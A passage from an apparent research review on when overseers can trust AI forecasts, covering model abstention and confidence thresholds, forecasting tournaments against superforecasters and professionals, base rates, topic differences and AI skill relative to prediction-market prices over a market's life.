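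The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but stayed below zero, the score for declining every question. The improvement is weaker evidence for stated confidence than it seems, because the average answer was losing points and declining at random would also have raised scores. The models were badly overconfident on these questions, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

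A model that abstains often may be reacting to the wording of the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 training stages of four small open models, using a prompt to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but average abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

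Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were much better at this comparison, but their abstention on their own answers rose by less than four points as the threshold rose. Frontier models seem to respond more. Moon cites a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored worse than a model that always abstains.

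Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,000 four-option questions and computed its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to decline. This confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o declined far better than the questions' difficulty did. More direct evidence that confidence affects the decision came from another model, Gemma 3 27B, when the researchers added a pattern associated with low or high confidence to its internal activity. Its abstention rate was 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

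The effect is loose, however. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small gain for so many refusals. Its confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90, which implies that at least about 80% of the forced answers in its most confident 43% were right. An overseer using that score could have chosen which questions to decline better than GPT-4o did, although the prompt that allowed declining may have distorted GPT-4o's choices by warning that some questions might have no correct option.

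Prompts can somewhat improve a model's choice of when to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, announced a reward for abstaining, and added principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without the new prompt and got 53% of those wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The announced reward for abstaining had a much larger effect than the penalty for error. Leaving out the request for confidence cut the share of questions answered to 25% and made the model worse at choosing which questions to refuse.

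In a fair comparison, at the same coverage, an ordinary threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the prompt for GPT-5 mini, with 32% errors. The prompt did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for the older Llama 3 8B. All three models still answered too often when given the prompt. The announced scores were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer had more than a 70% chance of being right. GPT-5 mini's answers averaged 0.29, and the other two models' answers also averaged less than the 0.4 they would have scored by abstaining.

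### Training a model to decline, or filtering its answers

Developers can instead train a model to abstain. A method called TruthRL gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Models trained this way make fewer mistakes, possibly because they have learned when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing TruthRL with a filter on the original model's answers, with both answering the same share of questions.

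Let w be the share of questions that the original model gets wrong, g the share that training corrects minus the share it spoils, and d the share that the method withholds and that the original model had wrong. At coverage c, the error rate among the answers given is

selective risk = (w − g − d) / c.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and each method answers 70. A filter that withholds 24 of the wrong answers leaves 16 errors among the 70, a risk of 23%. A trained model that also withholds 24 of the wrong answers, but changes five more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, leaves 11 errors, a risk of 16%. The trained model has the lower risk even though it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

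The real results were similar. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, and 84.6% of those rejected by a filter based on semantic entropy. TruthRL's average risk was 4.4 percentage points lower than the filter's. Its better answers lowered risk by 5.1 points, more than the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and filtered the answers afterwards. The table gives average risks at TruthRL's coverage. The probe listed there uses the model's internal activity.

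| Method | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Original model, filtered by semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Accuracy-trained model, filtered by semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy-trained model, filtered by a probe | 26.0% |

Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards, the probe-filtered model had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, so neither approach is clearly ahead on accuracy. The filter is much easier to adjust, because its threshold can be set for any coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. But accuracy training sometimes weakened the confidence signals. Semantic entropy was often considerably worse at ranking Llama 3.1 8B's answers after training, while a probe refitted to the trained model held up better. A feature tested on one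 version of a model may therefore work less well on the next.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, make a stronger case for training. They reward success with 1, abstention with an amount c between 0 and 1, and errors with 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning with these rewards often collapsed into abstaining every time, because a model that almost never attempts a problem gets almost no signal to start again. Their method instead maximises

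(1 − c) · ln P(success) + c · ln(1 − P(error)),

which penalises a vanishing chance of success so heavily that the signal survives.

On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model told to attempt every problem got 79.1% of them wrong, so it solved at most 20.9%. The most cautious setting cut wrong answers to 8.9% of problems and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points, to at most 17.8%. At that setting, the model therefore answered at most about 27% of the problems and got at least a third of those answers wrong. An overseer still couldn't take its answers on trust, despite the large fall in errors.

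Arora and colleagues' model also outperformed a model that was trained to be calibrated and abstained when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the two models were trained differently and the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better answers or better abstention. Arora and colleagues' results do show that training can make a model respond to requests for caution. On AbstentionBench, changing the instruction from a fairly bold setting to the most cautious one raised the model's abstention F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, from 0.47 to 0.68. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.59.

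### When the questions come from a new domain

A filter has to work on questions unlike those used to tune it. Kamath and colleagues studied this in 2020, before today's chatbots, by training a separate model to predict a question-answering system's errors. They found that the system's raw confidence could be unreliable in a new domain, and that the error predictor worked better when its training data included examples from outside the original domain.

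Terven and colleagues ran a current version of the test with Qwen3-14B. They trained a selector to judge the model's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and compared it with a calibrated filter based on the model's own judgement of whether its answer was right. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among accepted answers from 23% to 14.5%. When they applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the selector beat the filter on average. But 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and rejecting every answer would have scored better.

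The selector's ranking transferred from TriviaQA to NQ-Open better than its probabilities did. Its AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, so it still tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but a threshold set on TriviaQA let through too many errors. Some of those apparent errors were grading mistakes. In a hand check of 150 responses, 40 that automatic matching had marked wrong were correct. Fixing those grades still did not give the selector a positive score on NQ-Open.

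Moon found that how well a filter transfers between datasets depends on the direction. A filter calibrated on TriviaQA answered too many PopQA questions at a 75% threshold and did worse than always abstaining. One calibrated on PopQA was cautious on TriviaQA and did well at a 50% threshold. Moving from easier questions to harder ones seems to be the dangerous direction, and it is the more likely one for an overseer who calibrates on routine questions and then asks about an unusual event.

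### What carries over to forecasting

The argument for not letting the model decide whether to answer carries over best to forecasting. Models respond weakly to stated penalties and use their own confidence loosely, so an overseer does better to collect the feature and set the threshold separately. Zhang and colleagues' decomposition also applies directly to forecasting. When a new system has a lower error on the questions it accepts, the overseer should check whether it chooses questions better or simply forecasts better.

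Uncertainty means something different for forecasts than for questions that already have answers. A perfect system would get every trivia question right, but a perfect forecaster would still give a 60% probability to an event whose true probability is 60%. If an abstention rule treated that forecast as a "yes" answer with a 60% chance of being right, and required at least 75%, it would discard a perfect forecast.

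Agreement scores have the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers "yes" to that question in 60% of samples and "no" in the rest. The semantic entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. On a trivia question this would suggest guessing, but here the split matches the true probability. If the overseer asks for a probability instead and the model gives 60% every time, the answers don't vary. Evidence that agreement between factual answers reveals errors therefore doesn't establish that agreement between stated probabilities reveals them too.

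An event's outcome is also a much weaker label for a forecast than a correct answer is for a factual question. If a model names the wrong capital of Australia, grading that one answer is enough to show the mistake. If it gives 60% to events whose true probability is 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.26, while a perfect forecaster's is 0.25. The difference on any one question is either −0.09 or +0.11, depending on the outcome, and the average difference of 0.01 reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. A selector that learns from a few thousand trivia answers may need far more resolved forecasts to learn as much.

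AbstentionBench counts an expression of uncertainty as abstaining. This is reasonable when the question lacks a necessary fact, but it would be misleading for forecasts, because a forecaster who gives a 30% probability is both expressing uncertainty and answering the question.

Abstention experiments on answered questions most closely resemble forecasting when a forecast goes wrong because the model lacks an available fact. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin and a 50% chance to a bill passing in a vote that parliament has already cancelled. A feature that detects missing knowledge might usefully flag the forecast about the bill, but flagging the coin forecast would send the overseer looking for a better forecast that does not exist.

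## Tournament records: topic and base rates

A tournament record consists of forecasts that AI systems made before anyone knew the outcome. This makes it better evidence than a backtest, in which researchers put old questions to a model as if they were still open. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes how backtests go wrong. The model may remember the outcome from its training data, and a search engine may return pages written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't help enough. In one experiment that the synthesis cites, a 52% gap in Brier score remained. Another system seemed to beat the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952. It did so only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts did not receive, and its advantage did not reappear on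 a different set of questions.

Live tournaments avoid this kind of leakage because the answers don't exist yet. Two of them, ForecastBench and FutureEval, also separate their questions by type, so an overseer can ask whether AI forecasts deserve more trust on some types than others.

### ForecastBench and its two types of question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the tournament's data, reports that each round has 250 "dataset" questions and 250 "market" questions.

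Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from public records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices, temperatures and Wikipedia pages. One example is whether a weather station in Clermont-Ferrand will be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Forecasters can always find a base rate for these questions by looking up how often the same thing happened in the past.

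The market questions come from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Many concern one-off events, such as whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024. Such events have few past cases, and those are only loosely comparable. But forecasters can see the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due, and ForecastBench treats that probability as a market price.

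Market questions differ in difficulty, so the main leaderboard scores forecasters by their excess error, which is their squared error minus the market's squared error on the due date.

### How AI systems caught up on both types

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time any AI had done so. An anonymous entry also ranked above that median. On both question types together, the institute could not distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of systems built by Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind (for Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41). On a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

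The order of events fits the institute's view that language models have an advantage when the work is looking up data and establishing base rates. But the two milestones were only about two months apart. In January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that parity would come in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions. AI caught up with experts sooner on questions where a base rate was available, but by the summer of 2026 the availability of a base rate was little help in identifying where the best systems trailed experts.

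An AI can also match superforecasters without improving on the base rate. On a dataset question, an overseer's alternative to the AI is usually the historical frequency, which takes almost no effort to compute. If the AI and the superforecasters both did little more than look it up, they would perform equally well, but neither would improve on it.

A known base rate does not imply a small error. Many dataset questions ask whether a number will be higher on a later date, and for share prices or temperatures the historical frequency is often fairly close to 50%. Even the best possible forecast then has a high Brier score, as it would for a fair coin. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, found that models' forecasts stayed closer to 50% on questions from two economic databases and Yahoo Finance than on questions from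 Metaculus, Wikipedia and Polymarket.

### FutureEval's comparison with professional forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run a separate series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, with questions written by its staff. In the spring 2026 season, 173 AI systems (bots) forecast 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters (Pros) forecast 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not influence the choice, and combined their forecasts into one for each question.

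The score for each yes/no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 70%, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ −15.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, or about 18% less probability. In summer 2026 it was −0.26, and Wilson reports that neither the gap with the Pros that summer nor the change since spring was statistically significant.

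Metaculus also separated the results by type of question:

| Question type | Bots against Pros, second quarter of 2025 | Bots against Pros, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The spring results are only weak evidence that bots are now more trustworthy on numeric questions, where past data are often plentiful, and Metaculus warns against giving such conclusions much credence. The shared questions included 63 yes/no questions, 27 numeric ones and 9 multiple-choice ones. If scores vary as much within each type as they do overall, the gap between the numeric and yes/no results is less than 1.5 standard errors. The order of these two types also reversed within a year. An overseer who relied on the 2025 table in 2026 would have trusted the bots least on two question types, including the one where they then did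 best.

Metaculus' questions covered 17 topics, so the 99 questions with human forecasts would average fewer than six per topic, which is far too few to rank topics.

### What a base rate adds, and when it misleads

A base rate gives the forecaster a starting point that doesn't depend on how vivid or recent the evidence is. Suppose that a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, has an underlying rate r, and that the event in question has a true probability p. A forecaster who observes n independent cases and forecasts their observed frequency has an expected Brier score of

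p(1 − p) + (r − p)² + r(1 − r)/n.

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty. The second is the error from using a class that differs from the present case, and the third is the error from having few cases. With r = p = 10% and 50 past cases, the third term is 0.0018, which is negligible. With four cases it is 0.0225, the same as the penalty for a forecast 15 percentage points from the true probability.

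Choosing a class means trading off the last two terms. Suppose an overseer wants the chance that a particular coalition government will fall within a year, and the true probability is 25%. A broad class of 400 governments, of which 10% fell within a year, adds 0.0225 to the error for being the wrong class and almost nothing for its size. A narrow class of eight very similar coalitions, with an underlying rate of 25%, adds nothing for being the wrong class and 0.0234 for its size. The two classes are about equally useful here, but the forecaster can't know this because the true probability is unknown.

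Base rates misled expert forecasters on two questions from earlier tournaments. In early 2025, the Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl, while the bots gave 20%, and Musk did not attend. Metaculus attributes the Pros' error partly to relying too heavily on his attendance in the previous two years, a reference class of only two cases. On another question, the Pros expected China's youth unemployment to follow its usual seasonal decline, while the bots correctly allowed for the possibility that a sharp July rise would persist. The historical data were relevant, but the process behind them had changed. A longer record would not have helped the Pros, because adding old cases reduces only the sampling error.

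Even one-off events have a simple base rate. About 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus resolve "no", often because the status quo continues. In the spring tournament, where 33% of yes/no questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who gave 30% to every one would have scored about 0.222, only slightly better than always saying 50%. Any AI forecast that does worse than this is not worth having. Metaculus instructed its own bots to consider the status quo outcome and give it extra weight.

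### Whether telling models to use base rates helps

Schoenegger and colleagues tested this by varying the prompts they gave to four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of 37 other prompts changed it in one way, for example by telling the model to reason step by step or offering it a tip. The "Base Rate First" prompt told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust for the particular case.

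Most of the prompts made little difference. Telling models to reason in frequencies had the largest estimated benefit, improving the Brier score by 0.014. "Base Rate First" improved it by 0.011, about as much as step-by-step reasoning. These are gains of 5 to 6% on the models' average score of about 0.216. Schoenegger and colleagues describe references to base rates as slightly beneficial, but neither gain was statistically significant in their preregistered analysis. Telling models to consider several reference classes improved the score by only 0.004. Only two prompts had clearly significant effects, and both were harmful. One of them encouraged Bayesian reasoning, which in theory should start from a base rate, and worsened the score by 0.030.

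These models had no search tools, so they could use only the frequencies they remembered or guessed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mentioning base rates than about having them. A survey of people who built newer bots found a stronger association. After Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a correlation of 0.38 between calculating base rates and score among winners. However, careful builders may calculate base rates and also do many other things well. In the spring 2026 survey, none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significantly associated with performance after correction for the number of tests.

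### Differences between topics

Karkar and Chopra ran the most direct test of how topic affects forecasts. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold that ran between January and July 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. They removed questions with little trading and used a language model to discard those that tested no real foresight (such as "Daily coinflip"). They then drew 150 of the remaining 392 questions, 25 from each of six domains. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question "yes" or "no" and gave a confidence level, without web access. In a second run, the researchers also gave the models up to ten news snippets per question, all from before the question was created.

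The table gives the share of correct yes/no answers, first averaged over the four models and then for GPT-5, the newest of them.

| Domain | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
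| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |

Without news, the models did far better on geopolitics than on sports or finance. Adding news helped on average in finance and sports but hurt in entertainment and technology. GPT-5's accuracy rose or stayed the same in every domain when it was given news, so the harm came from the other three models. This harm may not apply to the systems of late 2026, which search for themselves and filter what they find.

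With 25 questions per domain, each question is worth four percentage points, and a typical figure for one model has a standard error of about nine points. Averaging over the four models reduces this error only a little, because all four answered the same questions. The difference between geopolitics and finance is large enough to take seriously, but most of the other differences are not.

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores and calibration errors, but some of these can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score there was 0.40. A forecast on the right side of 50% scores at most 0.25 and one on the wrong side at most 1, so the score could not exceed 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The cause may be that "confidence" was used in two senses. In one published example, a model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85, which seems to be its confidence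 in "no". In another, the answer was "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like the probability of "yes". Scoring both numbers as the probability of "yes" would penalise the first forecast even though its answer was correct.

The examples of failure are more informative than the averages. Karkar and Chopra name three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

- **Recency bias.** Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news said no, because the index was near resistance at 6,000 and little time remained. After reading headlines about record highs, it said yes.
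- **Rumour overweighting.** A model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It changed its answer after reading speculation that they were likely to rise, although the question required the tariffs to take effect.
- **Definition drift.** A model first read "MATS applications" correctly as referring to an academic programme that opens for applications each March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and with them the model answered a question about that event instead.

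All three errors involve base rates. The model relied on recent headlines instead of the index's normal movement, relied on reports of a possible policy instead of the usual delay before governments act, and chose the wrong reference class because of a shared acronym. An overseer can check for such errors by reading the model's explanation, without waiting for the outcome. For example, a forecast far from the base rate deserves a second look if its only support is a few recent headlines.

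Later work also finds differences between topics. In the Polymarket test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 scored better on weather than on sports, and TimeSeek also reports results by category. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which human crowds' forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential domains. An AI system that relies on crowd forecasts could inherit that bias.

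### The dispute over the human baseline

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that it is unfair to compare steadily improving AI with this fixed set of forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has substance. According to Good Judgment, the 39 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates. The superforecasters and the latest models also answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

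Dominus checked part of the adjustment by correcting for the different mix of prices in the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions and the questions that AI systems answered. This changed the superforecasters' excess error only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check can't show how a team of superforecasters would do today.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that the human figure is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member, while many AI entries are a single model. This objection does not apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

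FutureEval is the best reply to the complaint about old human forecasts because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. When Good Judgment published its criticism in July, it could cite Metaculus' earlier tournaments, which the Pros had won comfortably. The spring and summer 2026 results, published later, show near parity between the Pros and the bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

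### Copied human forecasts

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well on market questions by repeating the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In a *Financial Times* experiment summarised by Good Judgment, an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions as well as the market did, but said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If an AI's forecasts are mostly market prices, it may look reliable on a topic only because that topic has good markets.

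The institute runs ForecastBench's own models on the same questions with and without the price. On the tournament's index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. The models have no access to news, so their low score without the price is unsurprising, but the comparison shows that little of their score on one-off events came from their own judgement.

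Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 scored no better than the displayed market price. Cassi's system scored about 5.7 points above the price and the superforecasters 4.7, so neither was only copying it. The superforecasters saw the same prices and also used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders if they differ greatly. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01 in the version Bastani and colleagues described.

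Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and, after correcting for the number of tests, found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. Dominus says it compares entries with the price that forecasters saw, but the score subtracts the error of the due-date price, which is later and harder to beat. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do pass when tested on their own, and testing them that way is reasonable because others had singled them out before the analysis.

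An AI system's record on market questions may not carry over to events with no market price. FutureEval is somewhat closer to a test of forecasting such events, because the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, though they could still find market prices online for some of the events.

### What a breakdown by topic cannot show

Question categories are only a rough guide to whether a base rate exists. "Market question," for example, describes where a question came from. Good Judgment notes that the Forecasting Research Institute's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record and whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Extensive statistics exist for both.

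Categories also differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI scores 0.03 on nearly settled questions and 0.22 on open ones, whatever their topic. If 80% of geopolitics questions and 20% of sports questions are nearly settled, its average is 0.068 on geopolitics and 0.182 on sports. An overseer who trusted the AI more on geopolitics would be responding only to the mix of questions, because its ability is the same on both topics. Karkar and Chopra's results could have this problem, because their tables contain no baseline. If their geopolitics questions mostly asked whether some dramatic change would happen within months, answering "no" every time would also have scored well. On ForecastBench, half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so an average over them mostly reflects events that traders consider almost decided.

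Scoring a baseline on the same questions removes much of this problem, but the comparison needs more data than most tournaments have. In FutureEval's spring season, scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Detecting a five-point difference between two topics' true averages would therefore take roughly 100 questions on each topic, and the Pros answered only about 100 in the whole season. Topic also correlates with forecast horizon, the amount of news coverage and who chose the questions, and separating these would take even more data.

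Even a large comparison of scores on questions with and without a base rate could not establish that base rates make AI forecasts better, because the two groups of questions differ in many other ways. An experiment can change only the information the AI receives. In 30 runs, ForecastBench's models answered the same questions with and without a market price, and the price improved their score in 29 of them, so the price must account for the difference. Researchers could similarly give an AI the base rate on a random half of the questions, then score both the AI's forecasts and the base rates on all of them. This would measure how much the base rate helps the AI and whether the AI's adjustments make its forecasts more accurate than the base rate alone.

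## Comparisons with prediction markets: horizon and the state of the crowd

A prediction-market price is a hard baseline to beat because traders keep revising it until the question resolves. An AI that is more accurate than the price when a market opens may be much less accurate than the price by the close. An overseer who can see a price therefore needs to know when, and in which markets, the AI's forecast is more accurate.

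### Skill over a market's life

The most direct evidence comes from *TimeSeek* (April 2026), which tested ten models on 150 yes/no markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, with 30 markets in each of five categories. At five points in each market's life, each model made one forecast with web search and one without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models did not see the market price, which served as the baseline.

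Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, but its forecasts with search were still slightly worse than the market price, with an overall skill score of −0.068. The table breaks this down.

| Forecasts with search | Skill score of Claude Opus 4.5 | Models ahead of the price, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | 4 |
| A quarter of the way through | +0.059 | 1 |
| Halfway | −0.136 | 0 |
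| Three quarters of the way through | −0.165 | 0 |
| Just before the close | −0.829 | 0 |
| Price within 10 points of 50% (toss-up) | +0.301 | 7 |
| Price 10 to 20 points from 50% | +0.074 | 2 |
| Price 20 to 40 points from 50% | −0.188 | 0 |
| Price more than 40 points from 50% (near-certain) | −0.692 | 0 |
| Sports | +0.294 | 2 |
| Macroeconomics | +0.163 | 3 |
| Science and technology | −0.154 | 0 |
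| Politics | −0.379 | 0 |
| Financial markets | −0.609 | 0 |

Part of the difference between toss-up and near-certain markets is expected. A calibrated price near 50% scores about 0.25, so a better-informed forecaster can improve on it substantially. A calibrated price below 10% or above 90% scores at most 0.09, so a forecaster can improve on it only slightly but can do much worse. If Kalshi's prices were calibrated, Claude gained about 0.07 per forecast on toss-up markets and lost at most about 0.06 on near-certain ones.

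Dominus found the same tendency in 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts. The average entry did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. Its relative performance there was 0.035 better than where the price was close to 0 or 100%. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it, the difference was only 0.013, so the price is less useful for predicting where strong forecasters have an advantage.

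Claude's large disagreements with the market followed the same pattern. In the 303 forecasts where it differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the price 81% of the time on toss-up markets but only 20% of the time on near-certain ones. An overseer can see both the price and the disagreement in advance, but the researchers did not test whether a rule based on them would work on new markets.

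*TimeSeek* reports no confidence intervals, and its groups are small. The 129 toss-up forecasts are not independent, because one market can supply several of them, all with the same outcome. Suppose the price had a mean squared error of 0.20 just after opening, and the difference between its squared error and Claude's had a standard deviation of 0.2 across markets. Claude's gain of 0.033 would then be only about two standard errors. The later losses are less likely to be due to chance, since all ten models did worse than the price from the halfway point onwards, although their results are not independent because they all answered the same questions.

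Search raised every model's overall skill score by 0.14 to 0.59, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and point in time. Kimi K2 did worse with search at three of the five points. Search helped all ten models on sports and macroeconomics, but it hurt seven of them on politics and six on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) and fell far behind with it (−0.484). The researchers suggest that public web pages may lack the information that matters in some categories. That would explain why search failed to help, but it could only do harm if the models also gave too much weight to what they found.

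The number of searches is also visible, but it is hard to interpret. Claude's skill score was −0.811 when it made three or fewer searches, +0.109 when it made four to seven, and −0.115 when it made thirteen or more. Claude decided how often to search, so the count partly reflects the question. It may have searched least on nearly settled markets, where the price was hardest to beat.

### How skill can fall while forecasts improve

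An AI's skill score can fall even as its forecasts improve. Suppose early in a market's life the price has a Brier score of 0.20 and the AI has 0.17. The AI's skill score is 1 − 0.17/0.20 = +0.15. Just before the close, the price scores 0.05 and the AI 0.09, for a skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.05 = −0.80. The AI's error has almost halved, but the market's has fallen by three quarters.

These invented figures give skill scores close to Claude's near a market's opening and close. An overseer who can't see the market price would have more reason to trust the AI's later forecasts, which have about half the error of its early ones. If the overseer can see the price, they should prefer the AI's forecast early in the market and the price late in it.

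Skill scores also magnify late losses. An AI whose Brier score is always 0.04 higher than the market's has a skill score of −0.20 when the market's Brier score is 0.20, and −0.80 when it is 0.05. Skill scores can also magnify the benefit of search. In *TimeSeek*, that benefit looks greatest just before the close, when search added between 0.73 and 1.71 to the models' skill scores. If the market's Brier score was 0.05 at that point, an increase of 1 in the skill score would be a fall of only 0.05 in the AI's Brier score. *TimeSeek*'s tables give skill scores at each point but not the Brier scores behind them, so they don't show how much the models' errors fell.

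*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) scores the same temperature markets at several horizons, starting 48 hours before the day's peak temperature. Prices became more accurate gradually between 48 and 30 hours before the peak, and much faster in the last 12. The skill score of an AI forecast made two days ahead and never updated, measured relative to the market, would therefore fall fastest in those last 12 hours.

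### Three things called horizon

Researchers use "horizon" for three quantities that can vary separately:

- **Time to resolution** is how long the overseer must wait for the outcome.
- **Position in a market's life** is the share of the market's duration that has passed.
- **Distance from the training cutoff** is the time between the end of the model's training data and the forecast.

*TimeSeek* tests models at different points in a market's life. Its markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, so the halfway point could be anywhere from one day to about 168 days before the close. The results therefore can't show whether models lose their advantage because the outcome is near or because traders have had time to correct the price. The difference matters for a market that opened this morning on a match tomorrow. If the AI's early advantage comes from thin trading, the overseer should consider its forecast,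 but if the advantage depends on a distant outcome, the price is the better choice.

An early price may contain almost no information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that on Manifold, a market's creator sets the opening probability, which is 50% by default. A forecaster who beats that default before anyone has traded has only done better than chance. Kalshi works differently, and every market in *TimeSeek* eventually had at least $5,000 of trading, but there may have been very little on the first day. Few people may have traded in some of the toss-up markets on which models did well.

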